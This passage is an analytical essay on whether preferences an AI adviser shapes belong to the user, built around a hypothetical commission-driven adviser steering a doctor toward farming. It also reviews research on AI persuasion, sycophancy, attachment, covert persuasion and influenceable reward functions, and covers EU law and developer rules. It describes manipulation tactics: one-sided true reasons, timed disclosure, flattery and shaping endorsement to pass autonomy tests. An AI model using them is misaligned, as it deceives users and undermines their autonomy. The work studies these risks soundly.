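| Endorsement by higher-order desires | Whether she says she wants the wish to move her, and tries to strengthen or resist it | Anyone she talks to frankly | Accepting an endorsement that the adviser produced, or that she gives to please someone |
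| Self-respect | How she explains putting her own interests second, and whether she objects when others decide for her | A close friend or a skilled interviewer | Mistaking modesty or tradition for servility |
| Caring | Her feelings and efforts over months, as farming goes well or badly | Family, friends and colleagues | Seeing the observer's own values in her, or mistaking attachment to the adviser for love of farming |
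| Reasons-responsiveness and skills | Her answers about facts, risks and changed circumstances, and her record of changing her mind | A trained interviewer, often in one meeting | Passing someone who reasons well but can't act on it, or failing someone who merely disagrees |
| Social position | Her legal rights, her income, and whether she can leave her job or home | Anyone with access to the records | Doubting a wish because the person who has it is poor or dependent |

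Non-alienation is the hardest criterion to check from outside because the person may never reflect on the preference, and because the result may depend on the order in which she learns things. Later approval may be the closest available evidence. *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment* cites a study of psychiatric inpatients in which most of those who regained capacity approved of the treatment decisions others had made for them. But the treatment may have changed their standards as well as their understanding.

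The criterion is sometimes easier to apply than its place in the table suggests. If Nadia read an honest record of the talks and was still appalled weeks later, that would be strong evidence of alienation. Calm acceptance would be weaker evidence against it, because the adviser may have shaped the standards she used to judge the record. Non-alienation therefore seems harder to confirm than to rule out, which fits Ahlin's point that inauthenticity is easier to observe than authenticity.

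It is also debatable whether competence is much easier to check. Fischer and Ravizza's criterion is hypothetical too, and their imaginary interviewer would learn only what Nadia says she would do. In the earlier example, she recognised eight reasons to stay in medicine but would have acted on only one. An interview might reveal the eight without revealing that she would act on only one of them. This gap can be large, as it is for patients with anorexia who want to eat but can't. The high agreement figures are for judgements of capacity, and assessors might agree much less about whether a person would act on the reasons she recognises.

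Social position is easiest to check when it consists of laws, contracts and money. Informal power is harder to see because it may exist without being used. For example, a husband may be able to stop his wife from leaving even if he has never done so.

Ease of checking is also a poor reason to choose a criterion. A woman's bank balance is little evidence of whether a particular wish is her own. An institution that relied on social position because the records were easy to get would most often doubt the wishes of people who already have the least say over their own lives.

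## How a capable influencer could satisfy each test

Suppose Nadia's adviser was an AI system. The company that runs it earns a commission on farm sales and set it up to interest suitable customers in farming. If the company had earned its commission on boat sales instead, a year of talks with the system would have left Nadia wanting to sail. The system never threatened her, told her anything false or pretended to be human.

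Most of the criteria require Nadia's mind to be in a certain state, and a capable enough influencer could produce that state. So for each criterion, we can ask what would have to be true of her at the end of the year for her to meet it, and how close present systems come to making it true.

### Endorsement shaped along with the desire

Frankfurt's criterion requires that Nadia want her desire to farm to be the one that moves her to act. If the system only made farming attractive, she might disapprove of that desire. But a year of talks would also cover what sort of person she wants to be. If she has come to see the wish to farm as brave and her loyalty to the hospital as fear of change, she will endorse the wish. The same influence will then have produced both the desire and the endorsement. Unlike Friedman's housewife, who felt restless, Nadia may feel no conflict.

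Many existing systems would fail this test because they learn from the wrong evidence. The social media algorithms that Brown (2026) examines in *Recommended Selves* rank posts mainly by predicting whether a user will like, share or comment on them, and how long she will look. Such behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, thought it a waste of time or been distracted. An algorithm that counts all of these as interest will keep feeding desires that people would rather not have. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78 per cent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time without being paid to. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. If a feed had merely kept Nadia watching farm videos until two in the morning, she might have resembled the unwilling addict.

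An adviser Nadia talks to has better evidence of her second-order desires, because she tells it what she wishes she wanted. Brown suggests conversational systems partly for this reason. They would make it easier to serve those desires, but would also have an opportunity to shape them.

Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. Brown argues that House wasn't deferring to the algorithm, since she used its suggestions to raise a question it couldn't answer for her. But people can also misread their recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative content only because of where she lives. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down contact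 with her relatives. Nadia could make a similar mistake if the adviser truthfully remarked that she always cheered up when they discussed farms. She might take this as a discovery about herself, when the adviser had been raising the subject at the end of her worst weeks.

Momentary approval is even easier to obtain than endorsement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to look for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. A person is disempowered, in the paper's sense, if her beliefs are inaccurate, or if her value judgements or actions don't fit her own values. Transcripts rarely show this, so the study mostly measured the potential for it, as when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user lets it decide whether her partner is a bad person. Severe potential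 to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The team also studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when a user had visibly acted or judged against her own values, but the signs of this often included regret, such as "it wasn't me". Users seem to have disliked the influence mainly when they noticed it. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and the ratings can't show what the same users would have thought of a different reply. Still, a company that trained a system on such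 ratings alone could reward influence that users don't notice. Anthropic's training also uses a model that scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In a test with 360 invented prompts, a model of this kind didn't encourage disempowering replies much, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

### Reflection that starts from selected truths

Christman's test depends on how Nadia would react to an adequate description of her wish's history. The adviser could give her a true but incomplete description: night shifts exhausted her, she loved her childhood summers in the country, and she kept coming back to the subject. Being comfortable with that description would not satisfy the test, because an adequate one would mention the commission.

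A more patient company could get round this. The system could wait to tell her everything until after her month on the neighbour's farm, when she would take the news more calmly. Or the year may have changed the standards she uses to judge the news. If she now believes that everyone's ambitions come from somewhere and that all that matters is whether they suit the person, learning about a commission won't shock her. In both cases she knows the relevant facts and still wants to farm.

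Christman could reply that the system distorted the customer's reflection. On his account, distorting factors guarantee a particular result, but the company doesn't need a guarantee. If careful timing raised the share of customers who accepted the disclosure from four in ten to seven in ten, the increase would be well worth paying for, and each of the seven could truthfully say that she might have decided otherwise.

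Some evidence suggests that a conversation can change people's priorities even when the system recommends nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults completed three rounds in which they read a stranger's real dilemma, wrote advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, most first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The systems had instructions to support the person's thinking without recommending an action or advocating any value. The other participants read a fixed list of AI-written considerations.

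Compared with those readers, people who had used any of the three systems gave more priority to personal interests relative to social values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations probably affected what people had in mind while deciding, not their lasting values. But a temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it, as Nadia would if she resigned.

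### Real reasons from one side

Suppose the adviser gives Nadia thirty true and relevant reasons to farm and never mentions the case for staying. She can still recognise reasons to stay. If an interviewer described a flooded field or a sick parent, she would see it as such a reason and might act on it. She therefore meets Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard, which depends on how she would respond if she learned of such reasons, not on whether anyone tells her about them.

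Mele's requirement that Nadia's beliefs let her deliberate in an informed way is harder to meet. King George's staff controlled him by distorting their reports, but they could have controlled him almost as well by passing on only the accurate reports that favoured one policy. Mele could say that neither George nor Nadia is properly informed. He would then need to say how much of the other side a person must have heard, since nobody hears all of it.

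Current AI systems are very good at supplying many reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

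| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.

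The AI's lead in the policy experiments seems to have come from how much it said and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

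Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people are responding to what look like reasons. But they may also be responding to the length of the list, which they treat as a sign of a strong case. Nadia's thirty reasons could have worked in any of these ways, and we couldn't tell which from an interview about floods and sick parents.

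### Care built up by long companionship

Sripada's four marks of caring describe a person's present attitudes, not their origin. Companionship can produce all four. Pupils who take up the piano to please a teacher sometimes end up loving music. A system that asked Nadia every week about the seedlings on her windowsill might have a similar effect. None of the four marks would distinguish the attachment she developed this way from a love of the land that her grandfather had taught her.

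The evidence so far is about attachment to the AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that it would seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4. Users of these versions still reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month while their feeling that the chatbot understood them declined. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

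Wanting something more while liking it less resembles craving more than caring. These people were also attached to the wrong thing, the chatbot rather than anything it had talked about. If Nadia's feelings were like theirs, her interest in farming would probably fail the caring criterion, because it would fade once she lost access to the adviser. The criterion would not help if her interest no longer depended on the adviser.

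The adviser might not need to know her especially well. *Tailored to you (2026)*, a study in which 992 people sought advice from a language model every day for five days, found that repeated exposure drove several of the changes in how people interacted with the model more than personalisation did. Kirk and colleagues also found that giving a model a memory of earlier chats did not make it more likeable or engaging. But these studies lasted five days and four weeks, much less than a year, and personal knowledge may matter more later on.

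### Self-respect left intact or raised

The company can influence Nadia without damaging her self-respect, and might do better by raising it. Perhaps senior colleagues have talked over her for years, and the adviser was the first to treat her hopes as important. She now thinks her plans matter as much as anyone else's, so her wish doesn't come from a failure of self-respect, and she passes Wilson's test. Her new confidence also makes it harder for her brother to talk her out of farming.

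Benson's conditions are stricter because they also require this confidence to be rational, and some flattery would fail that requirement. Sharma and colleagues found that flattering agreement was the most common mechanism in conversations that might distort beliefs, and that in some severe cases the assistant confirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings. But Nadia is competent to run her own life, so an adviser that told her this would be giving her an accurate opinion of herself, even if the company profited from her having it.

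Other users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Unless they were role-playing, they would fail most tests of self-respect. A company that wanted its customers' wishes to count as their own would avoid producing such submission.

### The criteria that resist most

Full reasons-responsiveness is much harder to satisfy than the moderate kind. To make sure Nadia could act on every sufficient reason to stay in medicine, the system would have to show her the best evidence against its own suggestion and leave her free to act on that evidence. A wish that depended on her not knowing about the flooding would then disappear. Westlund's answerability offers similar protection, because Nadia's brother could raise objections that the system had left out.

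Few people are fully responsive to reasons, though, so requiring it would deny authority to most ordinary wishes. Full responsiveness would protect Nadia from a bad choice, but the company could still steer her wherever the reasons were evenly balanced. If farming and medicine would suit her equally well, she could hear the full case for each and the adviser's encouragement might still decide which she chose.

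Social power is hard to fake because it depends on a person's circumstances, not her state of mind. Talking to Nadia cannot give her savings, the legal right to resign, or a hospital job to return to after two bad harvests. If the company held her money and her lease, she would lack power over her life however free she felt. But Nadia, a qualified doctor with an income and full legal rights, had this power before the talks began, so Oshana's requirement does nothing to prevent the company from steering her. It would give more protection to someone whose adviser also controlled her housing or her contact with other people.

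Oshana might answer that a company able to redirect Nadia's wishes whenever it liked would already have power over her, even if it never used that ability. This seems a reasonable extension of Oshana's view. That answer would depend on what the company could do, which an observer could not learn from Nadia's rights or bank balance.

### Changed opinions and changed preferences

Nadia's case assumes a more capable influencer than any these experiments have tested. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, and someone can change her mind about a policy because she has learned about its effects, without changing what she wants. These opinions also mostly drifted back, like the attitudes in the choice-blindness experiments. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect.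 The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

Moral judgements are closer to what a person values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 for acts they had judged harshly and risen from 3.2 to 4.7 for acts they had judged mildly. The researchers infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but this evidence is rather indirect.

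The ratings might also have shifted without the chatbot's influence. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same things again. The neutral condition might not have revealed this drift, because ratings there averaged close to the middle and drift in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but with so few participants the result needs repeating.

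However, the best evidence about covert influence over a long period suggests that it has little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and let American voters get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about it.

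Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. This lack of openings could explain the small effect, but people whose earlier chats offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and moved no further. Brief mentions may have little effect. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

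These results make it doubtful that a chatbot can easily change people's minds in passing. They are less reassuring about Nadia, who comes every week to talk about her future, so the adviser never has to find a chance to raise it. In a smaller test closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented the topic either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

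None of these experiments tested whether a new preference would meet the philosophers' criteria. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they wanted the preference to guide them, tell them how they came to have it, give them the best case against it, and see whether they still cared about it months later. Many of the shifts described here would probably fail, if only because they faded. But a year spent discussing something a person already thinks about might produce a preference that passes.

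### The comparison with upbringing

A defender of the criteria could say that Nadia's case is no objection to them, because an ordinary upbringing works the same way. A farmer's daughter may learn from her parents both to love the land and to approve of loving it. They chose which truths to tell her, gave her reasons mostly on one side, kept her company for eighteen years and taught her to respect herself. Much of this is deliberate. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* traces the view that education should shape desires through habit back to Aristotle, and notes that democratic theory still holds institutions responsible for cultivating fairness and tolerance. If meeting the criteria through outside influence disqualified a preference, the daughter's love of the land would be no more her own than Nadia's preference is hers.

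The defender is right that outside influence does not by itself make a wish someone else's. If Nadia meets the criteria, the hospital should accept her resignation. But her case differs from the daughter's. A child has no settled outlook, and somebody has to bring her up, whereas Nadia already had a profession and values of her own. The daughter also heard from teachers and friends, and nobody planned their combined effect. And most parents want their child to flourish, while the company wanted a commission. None of these differences holds in every case, since some parents push a child into the family firm for their own benefit, and a good teacher may set out to change an adult's life.

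In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) instead distinguishes framing people's choices so that they reach an outcome chosen for them from helping them inquire with open-ended questions. On this view, an AI adviser could change Nadia's mind without making her less autonomous, as long as nobody had settled the answer in advance. The same distinction would separate parents who teach a child to question them from parents who don't. It seems better than the other distinctions, but Nadia's present attitudes would not show which kind of adviser she had, because she could endorse her wish, defend it and care about farming just as much with either.

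## Testing the influence instead of the person

If a company can arrange for Nadia to meet most of the criteria, examining her more closely won't reveal much. Her colleagues could instead examine the company's conduct, asking how much the adviser influenced her, by what means, and whether it left her free to hear other views and to stop.

The answers would not show directly whether Nadia's wish to farm is her own. The pianist whose parents forced her to practise may still have a love of music that is her own, and an honest adviser may guide someone towards a life that never suits her. But bad conduct by those who influenced a wish can limit who may rely on it. The hospital should accept Nadia's resignation either way, while a company that manipulated her has a much weaker claim to be giving her what she wants.

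### Which self to satisfy

Designers of AI systems usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, which scores each outcome, and assume that this function stays the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. In their model, a system's actions can change the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same outcome can score well in one state and badly in another.

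One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but each later one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores zero, three showings give

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. By the standards of his original self, the system should never show him the theories, and by those of his converted self, it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

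A designer therefore has to choose whose verdict counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose verdict counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | It can pay to change her early so that later moments score well |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Any change is acceptable if she ends up pleased |
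| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that path, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have anyway | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
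| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | It can favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of which may find the system worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

Some of these objectives resemble existing training methods. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on the judgements of people who compare finished replies, and Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because a reply can score well by flattering the judge or hiding information. Other objectives resemble positions in philosophy. Ronald Dworkin gives priority to the earlier wishes of a patient with dementia, which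 is close to initial reward, and theories about what a fully informed person would want rely on a privileged self.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use. The problem with initial reward is perhaps the least obvious, since a system that serves only a person's original preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

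Making the system plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It would protect Bob, because converting him gains the system nothing over two steps. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead can learn that users stop trusting it.

These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. The model also assumes that the designer knows every state a person could be in and what would move her from one to another. Real designers know much less, so their problem is harder.

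Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical structure can fit a story in which the influence seems good. Suppose the system gets Bob to take up running, which he hates on the first day and later wouldn't give up. The scores could be the same as before. If so, we can't judge from them whether the influence was legitimate, and we need to know something about how it worked.

### Limiting how far a system moves someone

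Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran build directly on this work in *Constructive Alignment*. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want and that much of this influence is welcome. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her.

One limit is reflective endorsement. At the end of some period, the person looks back on what happened, and her dissatisfaction must not exceed a set level. Another is bounded influence, which compares her preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, meaning some other course of events. When nobody can observe the preferences themselves, Kanwal and Tran allow a comparison of the choices they would lead to. For Nadia, let *p* be her probability of choosing medicine with the system and *b* her probability under the baseline. Bounded influence then requires that

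- the gap |*p* − *b*| stays below a limit at every step
- the gaps at all the steps add up to no more than a total budget

Suppose Nadia's probability of choosing medicine starts at 0.8. Without the system, it would have drifted down to a baseline of 0.7 because the night shifts were wearing her out. After a year with the system, it is 0.2. Her final self rates the path that led there 0.9 for approval on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the system passes the endorsement test. But the final gap from the baseline is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the limit is 0.2, the system fails the test of bounded influence.

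This improves on asking only for Nadia's approval, because the gap of 0.5 doesn't depend on what she thinks of the path. The same year of talks helped to produce her approval. It also depends on when she is asked, since she may feel differently after two bad harvests. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that a stricter version could require endorsement over a longer period.

The result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open and suggest that for an educational system the right comparison may be a human tutor. The company could say that its customers would otherwise have talked to a human adviser, who would have left Nadia at 0.35. The gap would then be only 0.15, and the system would pass.

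| Baseline | Nadia's probability of medicine under it | Gap from 0.2 | Within the limit of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.70 | 0.50 | No |
| Human adviser who earns a commission | 0.35 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Human adviser with no stake in her choice | 0.65 | 0.45 | No |

Nadia and the system are the same in each row. If the human adviser in the company's comparison also earned a commission, the result shows only that the system pushes her about as much as a salesman would. An adviser with nothing to gain might have left her at 0.65, and then the system would fail the test again. So the company shouldn't choose the baseline, especially after seeing the results. Whoever chooses it needs a reason to think the baseline is an acceptable way to influence someone, but the test was supposed to establish which influences are acceptable.

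Having no adviser is not always the right comparison either. Suppose a swindler was about to talk Nadia into buying a worthless farm, which would have left her at 0.1. The system shows her the real accounts, and she stays at 0.8. The gap is 0.7, the largest so far, although the system has only protected her from fraud. Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects harm such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Friedman's housewife might be such a person, but people who disagree about her upbringing would also disagree about whether she is.

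The baseline may also move. Once most people consult AI systems about their careers, each company can say that a customer who hadn't used its system would have used a rival's. If all the systems push in the same direction, each could stay within its limit.

Researchers could measure the gap by randomly assigning customers to the system or the baseline, much as Velez and colleagues did with covert political persuasion. This would need the company's cooperation, and it would show an average effect, not what happened to Nadia. The formula also compares averages, so it could miss opposite effects that cancel out. If the baseline is 0.7 and the system moves half its customers to 0.5 and the other half to 0.9, the average is still 0.7 and the measured gap is zero.

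The worst problem is that a limit on distance applies equally to good and bad methods. One adviser might move Nadia from 0.7 to 0.2 by introducing her to six farmers, two of them bankrupt, and going through their accounts with her. Another might cause the same change by praising farms whenever she was exhausted. Limiting the change to 0.2 would forbid both. Legitimate persuasion often changes people's minds by more than that, and a good teacher may hope for such a change.

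Two of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints are closer to tests of method. The first, epistemic integrity, is that a system must not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This could rule out the thirty true but one-sided reasons to farm. Suppose the best evidence puts the chance of the farm failing at 40 per cent. If Nadia's estimate was 35 per cent before the talks and 15 per cent after them, the system has made her belief less accurate without telling her anything false. The constraint would not rule out a shift in what she values, since it covers only factual errors. The second, empowerment, is that a system unsure what someone wants should keep that person's options open. An adviser that followed it would suggest a year's leave before a resignation.

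### Disclosure, criticism and leaving

A more direct approach is to ask how an influencer behaves, whatever the size of its effect. Three tests seem useful, and Nadia's brother could apply a rough version of each.

He could ask whether the company would be willing to tell her what it was doing. If its staff would be embarrassed to say, "We earn a commission on farms, so we set the system to interest you in farming," that is a bad sign. The company should tell her before the influence begins, because otherwise it could wait until she no longer minded. Most persuasion passes this test, since a campaigner or a teacher can usually announce her aims and carry on. But the test shouldn't require the influence to work just as well after disclosure. A coach who praises everyone has not manipulated a nervous player, even if her praise encourages him less once he knows.

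People often ignore disclosures, and some harmful methods, such as those used in slot machines, work even when disclosed. The company may also not know its own method. If it trained the system to increase sales, the system may have learned to mention farms at the end of bad weeks without anybody planning it. An auditor would find nothing wrong in the company's instructions and would have to test what the system does.

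Asking users wouldn't be enough. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, personalising the AI changed what participants did but didn't detectably change how favourably they rated it. A company that tracked only satisfaction would have missed the effect. Participants whose AI was personalised using their context did report feeling more influenced, so users may notice something.

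Nadia's brother could also ask whether the adviser leaves room for independent criticism. An outright ban on outside advice, like the sisterhood's rule in *Allcard v Skinner*, is easier to prove than subtle discouragement, such as the adviser repeatedly describing her brother's doubts as fear of change. Auditors could look for such discouragement by posing as customers, telling the system that a relative disagrees, and recording its replies. This test hardly restricts legitimate persuasion, because it doesn't limit how forcefully the adviser argues as long as other people can answer. But they may not be able to answer well, since her brother can't match a system that produces thirty reasons in a second, and another AI system run by the same company would not be an independent critic.

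Finally, he could ask how easily Nadia could leave the adviser. Outsiders can check part of this by counting the steps it takes to cancel and seeing whether she can take her records with her and whether cancelling triggers pleas to stay. Attachment is harder to assess. She might miss the adviser badly even if she could close her account in a minute, but people also miss good friends and therapists. It also matters whether she can leave the life she has chosen. Cancelling a subscription won't get her hospital job back, so an adviser designed to meet this test would raise the question, before she resigned, of how she could return.

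### The European rule

The European Union has made some of these distinctions law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that several conditions must all hold. With the wording of the article, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, they are roughly these:

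1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
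4. This causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The regulator's examples include chatbots that promote self-harm. Nadia's case is less clear. The adviser told her nothing false, but if it hid the commission and timed its advice for her weakest moments, a lawyer could argue that its technique was manipulative.

The company could not avoid the ban simply by saying that nobody meant to manipulate her. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not require that any human intended to deceive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. This is sensible for systems that learn their own methods, although it fits poorly with the word "purposefully" in the article.

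Harm is a bigger obstacle. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. If Nadia loses her savings and can't return to medicine, the harm is probably significant. If she becomes a contented and solvent farmer, and that was always the likely outcome, the article doesn't apply, however the company persuaded her. So the article doesn't protect people from acquiring preferences that aren't their own unless the manipulation is harmful.

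The guidelines protect legitimate persuasion. In DLA Piper's summary, a system persuades lawfully if it presents arguments or information that appeal to reason and emotion, and also explains its objectives and how it functions. This requirement is close to the disclosure test, and Nadia's adviser would fail it by not disclosing the commission. The adviser would be illegal only if the other conditions also held. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines also accept personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative". On ease of leaving, Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission counts dark patterns, interface designs that trick or pressure users, as a manipulative or deceptive technique.

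An authority that obtained the adviser's instructions and the company's payment records could establish what the adviser was selling and what it told customers. Showing that Nadia made a decision she "would not have otherwise taken" would be much harder. This is the baseline problem again, because the article does not specify whether the comparison is with no adviser, an honest one or a typical salesman. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would ultimately decide what the article means.

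### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its current form in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also includes a version of the disclosure test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may adjust much of its behaviour but may not have it manipulate users against their interests.

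These rules allow a good deal of legitimate persuasion. An adviser following them could tell Nadia that she sounds happier when she talks about farms, if that was true and relevant to her decision. The rules may not stop an adviser from giving thirty accurate, relevant reasons that all favor one side, although the constitution's broader concern for people's independent thinking counts against doing so.

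In October 2026, OpenAI revised its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The previous year's version made a more specific commitment, that OpenAI would not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

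When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said its models should avoid steering users with an agenda. This describes what is wrong with Nadia's adviser better than a ban on deception would, since the company had settled the answer before she asked. If the rule applied to everything, it would forbid some legitimate persuasion, such as a public health service's chatbot that openly tries to get people to stop smoking. But OpenAI also said users and developers could override most of the guidelines in that version, so the rule would protect Nadia only if the company running her adviser couldn't switch it off.

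Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Anthropic's version of the disclosure test is especially hard to check from outside because it depends on the model's own view of what it is doing, so it could miss habits the model hasn't noticed. The developers can search real conversations for signs of manipulation, as Sharma and colleagues did, but outsiders usually can't.

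OpenAI has begun to give some outside organisations access to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors. Assessors with this kind of access could test whether a model discourages criticism or steers users towards an answer that a developer has fixed in advance. To learn how a year of weekly talks with a model affects people, they would also need to follow users for a year, choose someone else for a comparison group to talk to, and compare the two groups.
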